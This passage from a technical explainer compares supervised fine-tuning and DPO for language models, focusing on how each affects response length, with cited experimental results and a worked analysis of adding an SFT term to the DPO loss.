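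Another possible reason for the weak effect of SFT on MATH-500 is the limit of about 2,300 tokens on training sequences. The chosen solutions averaged 2,232 tokens, so many must have exceeded the limit. If the software cut these off, SFT on them would have taught the model nothing about where to stop. In DPO, the limit could instead have trained the model to stop more directly than DPO normally does. The rejected solutions were longer and would have lost their end tokens more often, leaving nothing to cancel the end tokens of the chosen solutions.

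The length of the chosen responses also seems to matter in preference training. Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own preference loss on problems of different difficulty. With chosen solutions averaging 2,232, 3,637 and 3,681 tokens, answers on MATH-500 averaged 2,033, 2,468 and 3,130 tokens. They conclude that longer chosen responses lead to longer outputs. The full dataset doesn't fit this pattern, since its chosen solutions were shorter than the second group's (3,270 tokens) but its outputs were longer (2,954). The hardest group's longer outputs may instead reflect less training, because it contained only 52 problems, and three epochs at a batch size of 8 would have given about 20 steps instead of 50.

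*Less is More Tokens* (2025) used reasoning that a GPT-4o summarizer had compressed according to each problem's difficulty. SFT on this reasoning made outputs much shorter and gave them a clean, numbered format, but the model often reached the wrong answer. DPO alone shortened outputs much less, so they kept much of their original length.

The source of the short responses may explain the difference. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the short responses came from the model being trained, so DPO only had to make an existing type of answer more common. Compressed reasoning from another model may be very unlike anything the trained model would write. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 200-token chosen response, the pair's margin reaches 2 once each chosen token is about 10% more likely, if the probability of the rejected response hasn't changed. The pair's weight in training then falls from 50% to 12%,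 although the model may still almost never write in that style. SFT, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the examples until the model reproduces them.

It is less certain how far DPO would shorten answers if training continued, because in the stopping model such pairs push answers towards a single token. Hong and colleagues stopped training after 50 steps, so their results show that a short run can be safe, but they don't show that DPO settles at a useful length.

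### An SFT stage before DPO

When SFT comes first, it sets the response length from which DPO starts. *Less is More Tokens* reports that DPO after SFT corrected answers while keeping the concise style. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that, after SFT and DPO, answers to mathematics questions stayed close in length to those in the training data.

But an SFT stage doesn't prevent length growth. The Tülu 2 models had extensive SFT, and DPO still lengthened their answers by about 40%. Park and colleagues also saw large growth when they started from an SFT model. The mathematics pairs probably favored longer responses less, because the responses came from a model trained on a fixed step-by-step format and GPT-4o scored them on correctness and format. In general-purpose datasets, judges often choose between a brief answer and a fuller one.

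The SFT stage may not need to be large. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a total of 10,000 examples and found that using 10% or less of them for SFT substantially improved mathematics scores over DPO alone. Instruction following improved more gradually, where the base model's usual style was closer to the target style.

### An SFT term in the DPO loss

Developers can also train with both losses at once, adding SFT on the chosen response to the DPO loss with a weight $\lambda$:

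$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

In the stopping model, any positive $\lambda$ gives a finite best length, because the SFT term becomes infinite if the model never stops. That length depends heavily on whether the SFT loss is summed or averaged over tokens. The table gives the best mean length in tokens for $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting mean of 200.

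| Training pairs | DPO alone | With summed SFT loss | With averaged SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens always chosen over 200 | no limit | 305 | 1,770 |
| 225 and 175 tokens, longer chosen in 51% of pairs | no limit | 201 | 207 |

When only a small majority of the chosen responses are longer, either form of the loss keeps answers close to the length of the examples. When every chosen response is much longer, the averaged loss is too weak to keep them close. The same value of $\lambda$ can have very different effects in two training programs.

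Lu and colleagues tested a combined loss with $\lambda = 1$. The mean lengths below are in tokens.

| Model | Test prompts | DPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | AlpacaEval 2 | 372 | 308 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 422 | 380 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HH dialogue | 250 | 41 |
| Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR summaries | 54 | 41 |

The SFT term shortened answers in all four settings. On Tülu 2, which averaged 262 tokens before preference training, the term removed 58% of the growth in length under DPO. The TL;DR summaries ended up close to the 38-token average of that dataset's chosen summaries, but the HH answers were much shorter than the 80-token average of the chosen responses. Lu and colleagues generated these answers by always taking the most probable token, which could explain the difference.

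The SFT term's effect on quality varied more than its effect on length. On HH, the model trained with the combined loss beat the SFT model in 86% of comparisons, against 74% for DPO, but on TL;DR it won only 46%, against 61% for DPO. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the SFT term raised the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, from 51.8% to 65.8%, but lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.2% to 20.6%. The term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, including their weaknesses, so its value depends on how good those responses are.

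ORPO, the last method in Hong and colleagues' comparison, also combines an SFT loss with a preference loss, but its preference loss averages over tokens and uses no reference model. SFT's answers were longer than DPO's on MATH-500 and shorter on GSM8K, and ORPO's mean length was between the two on both benchmarks. An SFT term can therefore limit a useful reduction in length as well as unwanted growth.
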